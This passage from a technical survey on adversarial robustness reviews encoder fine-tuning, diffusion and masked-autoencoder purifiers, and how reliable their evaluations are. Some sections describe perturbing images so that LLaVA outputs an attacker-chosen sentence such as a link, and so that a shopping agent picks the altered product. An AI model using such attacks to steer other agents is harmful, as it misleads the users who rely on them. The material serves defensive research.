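A low loss therefore means that clean images keep nearly their old features and attacked images have nearly the same features as clean ones. The language model receives familiar input in both cases.

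Zero-shot classification survives for the same reason. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the similarity between an image and any text $t$ changes by a limited amount:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2 .$$

If the original feature vector has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, its similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1. This holds even for class names that never occurred in training.

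The argument has two gaps. As in all adversarial training, PGD only approximates the maximum, so a low loss does not prove robustness. The loss also constrains only the single vector that CLIP compares with text, whereas LLaVA uses patch tokens. The loss does not guarantee that these tokens stay the same under attack, so the evidence for using FARE in LLaVA is empirical.

### Clean and robust scores

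The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's CIDEr score for COCO captions and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. Each pair gives the result on clean images, then under attack at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues changed only LLaVA's image encoder.

| Image encoder | LLaVA captions | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.9% / 0.0% | 73.1% / 0.0% |
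| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 / 30.3 | 80.2% / 37.3% | 60.0% / 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 / 31.0 | 74.2% / 16.6% | 67.0% / 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 / 35.3 | 75.2% / 44.3% | 54.2% / 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 70.4% / 33.3% | 61.1% / 32.4% |

FARE trained at 2/255 kept 95% of LLaVA's clean caption score, compared with 85% for TeCoA, so it is clearly the better choice for a vision-language model. TeCoA is better for a classifier with ImageNet-like classes because it was trained on ImageNet labels, and it leads FARE there by 11 to 21 points under attack.

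On the other datasets, FARE's advantage is in clean accuracy. When both methods are trained at 4/255, FARE also leads by 0.5 points under attack, but that lead comes from PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes. FARE scores 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under attack, about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, both methods average 30.9% to 31.0% under attack.

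Clean accuracy also fell much more on some datasets than the average loss. On satellite photographs (EuroSAT), it fell from 62.6% with the original CLIP to 25.4% with FARE trained at 2/255 and 18.3% with FARE trained at 4/255. FARE uses no labels, but it still trains on a particular set of images, and its features may drift from the original CLIP's on images unlike those. A developer working with unusual images should measure clean accuracy before switching, or run FARE on images from that field.

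Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence of the attacker's choice, such as a link to a website. They used 10,000 attack steps because 500 were much less effective. At 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original CLIP, in three with FARE trained at 2/255, and in none with FARE trained at 4/255. Zero successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, so the paper's claim that such attacks are "no longer possible" with the robust encoder is too strong. Attacks that only aim to make the captions worse still reduce the caption score of the encoder trained at 4/255 by 60%.

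A new encoder also protects against images that attackers prepared with the old one. On images attacked through OpenFlamingo, another vision-language model built on CLIP, LLaVA's caption score fell to 25.5 with the original encoder but was 108.8 with FARE trained at 4/255. This protection is weaker against an attacker who knows about the switch, because the FARE weights are public too.

Many variants have followed, including two described in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*. PMG-AFT adds guidance from the original model to TeCoA, and TGA-ZSR adds guidance from attention. TGA-ZSR's original experiments used 64×64 images from 200 classes, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* found that the same settings worked less well on ImageNet. In October 2026, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* compared eight methods, with TeCoA and FARE still among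 them.

### Robust text encoders

A robust image encoder does nothing against an attacker who changes the text. This matters for image search and for image generators that use CLIP's text encoder, where one altered character can change the result. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, apply FARE's idea to text. With $f$ for the text encoder being trained and $f_{\text{org}}$ for the original, they minimise

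$$\max_{S' :\, d(S,S') \le k} \big\|f(S') - f_{\text{org}}(S)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $d$ is the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn sentence $S$ into $S'$.

Text can't be changed in the small steps that PGD takes, so the method, called LEAF, instead tries a space at 50 random positions in the sentence and keeps the position that does the most damage. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. Attacking 128 sentences this way took about 3 seconds, compared with 15 for the fastest version of an earlier attack, and training with it gave nearly the same robustness.

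LEAF raised accuracy under a one-character attack from 44.5% to 63.3% on AG-News, a news topic classification dataset. Changing a single letter can turn one word into another, so a model trained to ignore such changes starts to confuse real words. This harms image classification, which compares images with the text encoder's output. When the training attack was unrestricted, clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoided most of that loss by barring the attack from creating new English words. Only models with robust image and text encoders resisted attacks on both images and text.

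### What theory says about transferring robustness

TeCoA and FARE assume that a model can learn robustness once and keep it on tasks it has never trained for. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that this is possible in a simple setting. The transformer trains on $T$ tasks. For each new task, it receives $N$ labelled, unattacked examples and an attacked query, which it must classify by in-context learning, without changing its weights.

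Each example has a label $y = \pm 1$ and an input

$$x = y\,U a, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma) .$$

All tasks share the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and differ only in the rotation $U$. The benchmark is the robust Bayes error, the lowest error under attack that any classifier could achieve, even one that knew the task's distribution. Kumano proves that adversarial training across tasks brings the transformer's robust error to within roughly $1/\sqrt{T} + 1/N$ of this limit. After ordinary training, a fixed gap remains even with unlimited tasks and examples.

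The two-measurement example used earlier to explain non-robust features, with $\mu = (1, 0.1)$ and standard deviations of 1 and 0.05, shows where the gap comes from. The best weights for clean data are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu = (1, 40)$. Against an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2, the best weights are

$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu \approx (0.83,\, 0.47), \qquad \text{with } \tau \approx 0.21 ,$$

where the size of the attack determines $\tau$. The first set of weights classifies 99% of clean inputs correctly but only 9% under attack. The second gets 85% and 80%. Ordinary training teaches the transformer to infer the first kind of weights from its examples, and more clean examples only make that inference more precise.

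The gap vanishes if the useful directions in the data all have the same variance, because both formulas then point the same way. Kumano writes $r$ for the number of distinct variances among those directions, so ordinary training falls short only when $r \ge 2$ and there is an attack to resist. The main theorem also assumes the following:

- The transformer uses linear attention, without the softmax of real vision transformers, and has at least $r$ layers.
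- The attacker's $\ell_2$ budget is smaller than the length of $\mu$, so the attack cannot cancel the signal.
- The loss is smooth and convex and always falls as the model becomes more confident in the right answer.
- Training finds the best possible weights within a size limit. For gradient-based training, Kumano proves convergence only in a two-layer case that trains a single matrix.

The least realistic assumption is that tasks differ only by a rotation. Moving from pets to satellite images changes much more than orientation, and FARE's losses on EuroSAT show that real transfer can fail. The proofs also show that adversarial pre-training can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data. For $d$-dimensional inputs, robust prediction can take on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples to get within a given distance of the best possible error, whereas ordinary prediction needs one.

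Kumano also tested small six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on pairs of image classes absent from training. On Caltech-256, adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, but clean accuracy fell by 10 points. These results suggest that the robustness gain doesn't depend on linear attention. However, the 52.8% robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is only slightly above the 50% that guessing would score on a two-class task.

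### When fitting the attacked training images does no harm

A large transformer can fit its attacked training images almost perfectly, which might be expected to hurt its accuracy on new ones. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that it need not. In their data model, one patch of each image carries the class signal, a vector of length $\|\mu\|$, and every other patch is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ at right angles to the signal. The attacker can move each patch by up to $\tau$. The error on new attacked images is then at most

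$$\exp\!\left(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2}{\sigma_p^2}\right),$$

for some constant $C$, after simplifying the paper's expression. The error is small when the signal that remains after the attack is strong compared with the noise.

The size of the attack also determines what the network learns. With small perturbations, attention learns to pick out the signal patch. Moderate perturbations cancel the updates needed for this, so attention stays nearly uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still classify well, but it needs a stronger signal or more training images.

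The proof covers one softmax attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer, trained from small random weights with a very low learning rate. The number of dimensions must be much larger than the square of the number of training images, while the number of patches stays fixed. The proof doesn't include pre-training, so the theorem doesn't apply to TeCoA or FARE. Real training also doesn't always follow the pattern. For example, Liu and colleagues saw overfitting on CIFAR-10.

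## Removing adversarial perturbations by reconstructing the image

Purification tries to remove an adversarial perturbation by rebuilding the image before the classifier receives it, whereas adversarial training changes the classifier so that it withstands attacked images. A reconstruction model, usually one pre-trained to repair damaged images, does the rebuilding. Masked autoencoders already provide such a model, because their pre-training produces a decoder that most users discard.

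Published robustness figures for purifiers should be read more cautiously than those for adversarial training, because many fell by tens of percentage points when later attacks targeted the purifier and the classifier together.

### De³, a defence built from the pre-training decoder

You and colleagues designed De³ (denoising by decoder for adversarial defence) along with a pre-training method called noisy image modelling (NIM). NIM copies MAE or SimMIM but adds Gaussian noise to the image where they mask patches. With encoder $f$, decoder $g$ and a pixel error $D$, it minimises

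$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(g(f(x + \sigma\xi)),\, x\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I) ,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The defence has three stages:

1. In pre-training, a ViT-Base encoder and its decoder learn to remove noise from ImageNet photographs for 800 epochs, without labels. Each image gets its own $\sigma$, drawn from a gamma distribution with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 15 on the 0 to 255 scale.
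2. In fine-tuning, a copy of the encoder becomes a classifier $c$. It trains for 100 epochs on images that the frozen encoder and decoder have already reconstructed from noise, because even a good reconstruction differs a little from a photograph.
3. In use, the system adds fresh noise to the incoming image $x'$, reconstructs it and classifies the result, so the prediction is $c(g(f(x' + \sigma\xi)))$.

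Varying $\sigma$ during pre-training lets the user change the noise level later. Models pre-trained with $\sigma$ fixed at 25, 75 or 150 reconstructed images well only near the level used in training.

### What the noise does to a perturbation

An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can change a red value of 120 by at most 4, for example to 124. If De³ then adds noise with a standard deviation of 70, the value falls between 54 and 194 about two thirds of the time. That standard deviation is 17.5 times the attacker's change, so the change is almost undetectable in a single pixel. The decoder has to estimate the original value from the surrounding pixels and from what it has learned about photographs, and You et al. expect it to remove the perturbation along with the noise.

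This comparison of single pixels makes the defence look stronger than it is, because an attack changes all 150,528 values of a 224×224 image in a coordinated way. If each value moves by 4, the perturbation has a length of $4\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 1{,}552$ brightness levels. Noise with a standard deviation of 70 in each value has the same standard deviation along the direction of the perturbation, so the perturbation is 22 times larger than the noise in that direction. Someone who knew the direction could easily detect the perturbation despite the noise.

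The perturbation therefore survives if the decoder reconstructs it as part of the picture instead of removing it as noise. A fine, random-looking pattern will probably disappear. A faint, smooth change in brightness is harder to remove because averaging over a 16×16 patch reduces the noise from 70 levels to about 4.4, roughly the size of the attacker's change, and averaging over a larger area reduces it further. An attacker who can compute gradients through the decoder can search for patterns that it preserves.

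### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

The table gives ImageNet results from You and colleagues for ViT-Base at 4/255. "Refilling masks" means hiding 75% of the patches and filling them in with MAE's decoder, which is the closest equivalent to De³ for an ordinary masked autoencoder.

| Pre-training and defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, no defence | 83.05% | 28.29% | 0.25% | 0.00% |
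| MAE, refilling masks | 44.96% | 36.38% | 11.58% | 2.58% |
| NIM-MAE, no defence | 82.58% | 31.66% | 0.31% | 0.00% |
| NIM-MAE, De³ with noise 70 | 78.68% | 53.66% | 34.61% | 23.24% |
| NIM-MAE, De³ with noise 140 | 70.69% | 53.12% | 39.82% | 33.70% |

Learning to remove noise does not by itself make the encoder usefully robust, since NIM-MAE's accuracy also falls to zero without the defence. The gain comes from reconstructing the image at test time. Doubling the noise raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 10 points but lowers clean accuracy by 8 points.

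Refilling masks fails because the visible patches keep the attacker's perturbation at full strength, and a quarter of the image isn't enough to rebuild the rest accurately. Reconstructions averaged a PSNR of 20.9 dB with MAE, compared with 27.4 dB for NIM-MAE at noise 70 and 24.9 dB at noise 140. You and colleagues describe fine-tuning on reconstructed images only for the NIM models, which may explain part of the gap in clean accuracy. Results were similar with SimMIM, where accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.82% for refilled masks and 32.46% for De³ at noise 140.

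At a noise level of 140, De³ matched an MAE model that You and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned for about the same training time. The MAE model's accuracy was 69.67% on clean images and 34.56% under AutoAttack. Later adversarial training recipes do much better, as You and colleagues acknowledge. AdvXL's ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet alone, reached 52.5% under 20-step PGD.

The De³ figures are upper limits on accuracy under attack, and probably loose ones. At noise 70, accuracy was 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD, so the PGD attack was clearly too weak. You et al. used AutoAttack's setting for randomised defences, but their main experiments include no attack designed for De³. Such an attack would be easy to build because the whole defence is two ordinary transformers in a row.

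### MAEP

Chen and Lu (2025), in *Adversarial Masked Autoencoder Purifier with Defense Transferability*, train a masked autoencoder directly on attacked images. Their purifier, MAEP, receives an attacked image $x_a$ with half of its patches hidden and has to output the whole clean image $x$. With $P$ for the purifier and $M$ equal to 1 on visible patches and 0 on hidden ones, the loss is

$$\big\|M \odot \big(x - P(M\odot x_a)\big)\big\|_1 + \big\|(1-M) \odot \big(x - P(M\odot x_a)\big)\big\|_1 .$$

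The first term trains the network to clean the patches it receives, and the second trains it to fill in the hidden ones. MAEP hides no patches at test time, so a short extra round of training on complete images adjusts the decoder to them.

Using small patches matters more for robustness than masking. When half the patches were hidden in training, the reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.73% with 2×2-pixel patches and 55.75% with 8×8-pixel patches. With 2×2 patches, hiding half gave accuracy 2 points higher than hiding none, but hiding a quarter gave accuracy 2 points lower, so the benefit of masking is uncertain.

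Those robust accuracies don't measure performance against an attacker who knows about the purifier. On CIFAR-100, MAEP scores 73.67% on clean images and 76.22% under AutoAttack. An attacker can submit the image unchanged, so a competent attack on the purifier and classifier together can't raise accuracy. Chen and Lu suggest that the purifier mainly learned to map attacked images to clean ones. That would explain the result if the attacker had targeted the classifier alone, and they describe no attack computed through the purifier. MAEP's scores therefore can't be ranked against those of purifiers that faced such an attack.

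### AMRM-Pure

De³ and MAEP reconstruct an image in one pass. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead edits the incoming image itself, step by step, to make it easier for a masked autoencoder (MAE) to reconstruct. The idea came from how MAE's attention changes when an image is attacked. When MAE fills in a hidden patch of a clean photograph, it attends mostly to similar patches, such as a second hole in a roll of tape when the first is hidden. In an attacked photograph, attention shifts to distant, unrelated patches, and the reconstruction gets worse.

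The defender can't measure how far attention has moved without the clean image, but can measure the reconstruction error $L_{\text{rec}}$. Dou and colleagues prove a lower bound on this error that rises with the shift in attention, and they found that the two rose and fell together on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their purifier therefore lowers the error by running PGD in reverse:

$$x^{s} = \mathrm{Clip}\Big(x^{s-1} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1})\big)\Big) ,$$

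where $\lambda$ is the step size and the clipping keeps the total edit small. They apply it to MAE and to MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also trains on masked images. A further version fine-tunes the purifier with the classifier's loss, which makes it partly a form of adversarial training.

The table shows results under PGD with 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. DiffPure, an older diffusion-based purifier, had the advantage of a larger classifier on CIFAR-10.

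| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.50% / 42.20% | 77.51% / 30.15% |
| AMRM-Pure with MAE | 88.57% / 40.53% | 67.53% / 24.75% |
| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT | 92.03% / 50.57% | 75.52% / 32.29% |
| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 93.11% / 62.13% | 79.52% / 36.87% |

With an ordinary MAE, the method did worse than DiffPure on both datasets. Its main results are due to the stronger image generator and the fine-tuning.

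The formula also gives a reason to doubt the tests, because its sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. An attacker who differentiates the formula exactly as written therefore learns nothing about how the edits respond to a perturbation. Dou and colleagues state that they used exact gradients, but a test that replaces the sign with a smooth function would be more convincing. They also tried an attack designed to produce both a low reconstruction error and a wrong label. In its most aggressive setting, it left the plain MaskDiT version with 87% accuracy, compared with 51% under PGD on CIFAR-10. Because it was so much weaker than PGD, it adds little evidence of robustness.

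### Diffusion purifiers and NADD

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds noise to the incoming image up to a chosen level and then runs these steps to remove it. De³ does the same but removes the noise in a single step. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as the noise grows. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out that this doesn't guarantee the restored image will have the right class, because enough noise also erases the object and the diffusion model may then draw a different one.

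NADD adds much more noise than DiffPure and compensates by pulling each early denoising step back towards the input. With $\hat{x}_i^{\text{denoised}}$ for the result of an ordinary step, the update comes to

$$\hat{x}_i = (1-w_i)\,\hat{x}_i^{\text{denoised}} + w_i\,(x + u) ,$$

where $x$ is the incoming image and $u$ is a random shift whose length lies within a set range. The weight $w_i$ shrinks as the noise falls and drops to zero before the end. The early stop is essential because $x$ may itself be attacked. When Nguyen and colleagues left the correction on until the last step, robust accuracy was close to zero, since the model rebuilt the perturbation along with the picture.

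They report 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255, and call this a record for both purification and adversarial training. The claim is wrong for adversarial training, where AdvXL reaches 71.0% at the same budget and the best model on RobustBench reaches 62.12%. They compare their result only with older models, which reach at most 39.11%.

### Retests with gradients through the purifier

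An attacker who wants to fool a purifier and a classifier together has to differentiate through both. DiffPure unintentionally made this hard because it runs its network dozens or hundreds of times per image. Ordinary gradient computation stores the intermediate results of every run, which can exceed the memory of a graphics processor, so early tests relied on approximations. The table shows the results Nguyen and colleagues list for one model, DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which has a clean accuracy of 90.07%.

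| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA, averaged over random draws | 81.45% |
| AutoAttack | 63.06% |
| PGD, averaged over random draws | 46.84% |

The last figure comes from Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). To fit the gradient computation in memory, they ran the purifier with fewer, longer steps, then used the resulting gradients to attack the full purifier. *ADBM* (2024) removed that approximation through gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others. Using 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, it measured 45.83%, so the approximate gradients had been nearly as effective.

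BPDA broke several older purifiers by treating them as if they return the image unchanged, but it works poorly on diffusion purifiers because they change the image too much for that approximation to hold. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression altered clean images little, while diffusion purifiers altered them considerably. A high score under BPDA is therefore almost no evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) used checkpointing to attack diffusion purifiers and a related family, and again found weaknesses that approximate gradients had missed.

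The remaining robustness may come more from randomness than from removing the perturbation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random numbers the purifier will draw. It concludes that diffusion purifiers rely mainly on randomness to evade the attack and cannot remove perturbations. *ADBM* offers some support, because removing the randomness from its denoising steps lowered robust accuracy from 45.83% to 41.21%, although clean accuracy rose by 3 points. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also found that purification usually smooths a perturbation and seldom restores the original image.

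Randomness is a legitimate defence if the attacker can't predict it, but it is weak if the attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose the system classifies an attacked image correctly in 60% of random draws. If the attacker submits the image ten times, the system has a $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, chance of being right every time. A majority vote over many draws reduces this problem but multiplies the computation needed.

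*TARO* (2026) describes DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes and limits them by a measure of visual similarity instead of an $\ell_\infty$ budget. DiffBreak reduced a DiffPure variant and a one-step denoiser to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Because its limit is looser, this result doesn't replace the figures near 46%. The result is consistent with the arithmetic for De³, in which smooth changes were the hardest for noise to hide.

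### Which purifiers can be ranked

Most comparisons include DiffPure, so it can serve as a reference point. The table shows its ImageNet score at 4/255 in three papers, beside the score of the purifier each paper proposes.

| Paper | Attack | Proposed purifier | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NADD* | AutoAttack | 44.23% | 38.71% |
| *AMRM-Pure* | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 36.87% | 30.15% |
| MAEP | AutoAttack | 73.94% | 67.11% |

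DiffPure's score ranges from 30% to 67% depending on the test, so the choice of test matters more than the differences between purifiers. NADD and the best AMRM-Pure model each beat DiffPure by 6 to 7 points, so these margins don't show which of the two is better. Even comparisons within one paper may be inexact, since Nguyen and colleagues copied the results for competing methods from the original publications.

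Comparing purification with adversarial training needs a further precaution. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found that adversarially trained models do better under PGD with averaged gradients, while purifiers do better under AutoAttack. Whoever picks the attack can pick the winner, so the fair method is to take each defence's worst result. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same classifier architecture, this changes the ranking:

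| Defence | PGD, averaged | AutoAttack | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | 59.52% | 71.09% | 59.52% |
| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 62.13% | 75.83% | 62.13% |
| Adversarial training, as listed in *NADD* | 66.01% | 63.38% | 63.38% |

Under AutoAttack, both purifiers appear to beat adversarial training by at least 8 points. In their worst results, AMRM-Pure trails adversarial training by about 1 point and NADD by about 4, though both gaps are within the margin of error for the 512 images used to test each purifier. Larger adversarially trained models have since reached about 75% under AutoAttack, and no purifier here comes close to that under its strongest attack.

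The purifiers DiffPure and NADD still have an advantage that these figures don't show. They are trained without any attacks, whereas an adversarially trained model usually does best against the norm it was trained on.

### Screenshots that AI agents read

Software agents based on vision-language models read web pages as screenshots, and strangers supply much of the content on those pages. A seller could perturb a product photo so that a shopping agent picks that product. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers against this threat with an agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

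Each test page measured 960×540 pixels and showed five products. The agent had to choose the one named in the search box, and the attacker could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The changes were clearly visible, but two people recognised the products in the altered photos at least as well as in clean ones. Without a defence, the attacks made the agent choose the altered product on 43 of 60 pages.

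Most diffusion purifiers first shrink the image to 256×256 pixels, which ruins small text. On questions about photographs that contain writing, shrinking lowered the agent's clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution and voting over 20 draws lowered it by 4.0 points.

The main comparison is between an attacker who knows only the agent's model and one who also knows the defence. The second attacker ran 60 steps of PGD through the whole defence, using exact gradients for every denoising step and BPDA for JPEG. DC-4 is a four-step version of the Divide-and-Conquer purifier, which adds extra noise to the regions the model attends to. DC-4⁺ uses more noise in the remaining regions.

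| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy, uninformed attacker | Accuracy, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4⁺ | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion at one fixed noise level (0.2) | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 16 | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |

When the attacker knew the defence, DC-4 scored 30 points lower and JPEG gave almost no protection. The diffusion purifiers still did far better than the simple methods while losing a similar amount of clean accuracy. On 60 test pages, DC-4's score of 57.5% has a 95% interval of 45% to 70%.

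Lin and colleagues checked whether their attack had run long enough by continuing it to 180 steps on 20 pages and adding a restart. Accuracy fell from 95% to 80% for the fixed noise level and from 97.5% to 95% for DC-4. The attack on the fixed noise level had clearly not converged, so 50.8% is too high. The DC-4 check is hard to interpret because it starts at 97.5%, whereas the main test gave 57.5%. The main test takes the worst of three perturbations per page, and the check presumably covers fewer of them. If so, the check doesn't show that the most damaging one had converged.

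A second check, for masked gradients, raised the perturbation budget on 10 pages. DC-4's accuracy was 70% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The drop at the largest budget is reassuring, but the lack of one between 8/255 and 24/255 is a mild warning sign, and ten pages are too few to settle the question. Lin and colleagues themselves call the informed-attacker figures upper bounds.

### Choosing the noise level

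The purifier must add enough noise to remove the perturbation without destroying the picture. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that short diffusion runs were easy to attack, though many purifiers preferred them because they preserve clean accuracy. It also found that long runs reduced clean accuracy so much that robust accuracy fell too. Lin and colleagues measured the same trade-off on shopping pages, against an attacker who didn't know about the purifier. The noise level is a fraction of the diffusion model's full schedule.

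| Noise level | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 points | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 point | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

A level of 0.2 achieves most of the gain, and 0.4 is worse than 0.3 on both measures. An informed attacker could raise the best level, as the results for DC-4⁺ hint, so the developer should plot this curve using an attack through the purifier.

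Estimating the noise level for each image worked less well than using a fixed level. SSNI, a purifier that makes this estimate, kept 56.7% accuracy on the same pages, compared with 75.0% for a fixed level that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount. SSNI's estimator hardly raised the noise for smooth perturbations because it treated them much like ordinary picture content.

The best noise level also depends on how many images an attacker alters. With You and colleagues' figures, De³ at noise 70 makes fewer errors than no defence only if more than 16% of images are attacked at the full budget. Noise 140 makes fewer errors than noise 70 above 43%. If an error on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as one on a clean image, these thresholds fall to about 2% and 7%. The operator can change De³'s noise level without retraining. In one setting, De³ raised accuracy under ten-step PGD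 from almost zero to 31.25% and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points.

### Running costs

De³ adds one pass through an encoder and a small decoder, so it somewhat more than doubles the computation needed to classify an image. MAEP also takes a single pass, which Chen and Lu timed at 0.009 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 10.56 seconds for DiffPure.

Diffusion purifiers have become faster, though by less than the largest reported speed-ups. Nguyen and colleagues report a 47-fold speed-up for NADD over Lee and Kim's purifier, which runs the diffusion model eight times. NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 46.98 for Lee and Kim's purifier. DiffPure takes 4.13 seconds on the same processor, so NADD is about four times as fast as DiffPure. AMRM-Pure with MAE took 31.5 seconds for ImageNet pictures in batches of 32 on an older A40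 processor, compared with 81.5 for DiffPure.

For the shopping agent, cutting Divide-and-Conquer from 200 denoising evaluations to four (DC-4) reduced the time per page from 45.6 seconds to 1.05 and barely changed accuracy against the uninformed attacker. Voting takes longer because it needs several draws. On photographs with text, one DC-4 draw took 1.41 seconds, so a 20-draw vote takes about 28 seconds per photograph if the draws run one after another. That vote lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 4.0 points. Averaging four draws would take under 6 seconds, but it lowered clean accuracy by 10.8 points.

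## Protecting a model that cannot be retrained

Some deployed models cannot be changed, for example because the supplier delivered only the finished file or because a language model depends on the exact features of its image encoder. The operator can still change the image before it enters the model, add extra tokens alongside it, or correct the features that the model outputs. Purification changes the image by reconstructing it, usually with a large generative model. Several newer defences need far fewer resources.

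As with purifiers, an attacker who knows the add-on can run PGD through it and the model together. Most published scores for these defences come from attacks that did not account for at least part of the add-on.

### CeTaD

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Plug-in Defenders*, place a second pre-trained transformer in front of the deployed classifier. In their method, CeTaD ("Considering Pre-trained Transformers as Defenders"), this transformer $D$ computes a correction, and the classifier $M$ receives the image plus the correction:

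$$\hat{y} = M\big(x + D_\phi(x)\big) .$$

Training leaves $M$ and nearly all of $D$ frozen. It changes only $\phi$, the weights of the layer normalisation, which rescales each token $z$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - \mathrm{mean}(z)}{\mathrm{std}(z)} + \beta .$$

Here $\phi$ consists of all the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$. A transformer the size of ViT-Base has 12 layers with two such operations each, so $\phi$ contains 12 × 2 × 2 × 768 = 36,864 of its 86 million weights. With so few weights to adjust, CeTaD can train on one attacked image per class, which is ten images for CIFAR-10. The table shows its results with a WideResNet as the deployed classifier.

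| Defender | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.75% | 0.00% |
| BERT | 68.75% | 44.34% |
| ViT | 82.81% | 30.27% |

BERT is a language model trained only on text, so it is surprising that it protects an image classifier. Wu and colleagues drew on the idea that pre-trained transformers can carry out general computations. On this view, attention learned from sentences can relate the parts of any sequence, and rescaling the tokens is enough to redirect it.

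A more mundane explanation is that almost any sizeable change to the image can disrupt a perturbation computed for one network. BERT's correction lowers clean accuracy by 25 points, so it clearly changes the image a lot, while the ViT's lowers it by 11 points and protects less. Comparing BERT with a randomly initialized transformer tuned in the same way would help to distinguish the two explanations.

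The test used 512 images, so the robust accuracies have a margin of error of about 4 points, which is smaller than the 14-point gap between the two defenders. But the results come from a single random seed, and with only ten training images, a different ten might change the ranking.

Whether the attacker had access to the defender matters more. The paper's abstract describes tests of effectiveness, transferability and individual components, but mentions no attack computed through the defender. The 44.34% result also suggests that the attacker had no such access. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 by adversarially training a whole network on the full dataset, and it would be surprising if tuning layer normalisation on ten images did nearly as well. It is safer to read 44.34% as a measure of protection against someone who attacks the WideResNet alone.

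Even against that attacker, CeTaD helps only if attacks are common. With these figures, the ViT defender results in fewer errors than no defence when more than 27% of images are attacked, and the BERT defender results in fewer errors than the ViT above about 50%.

### Dithering the input

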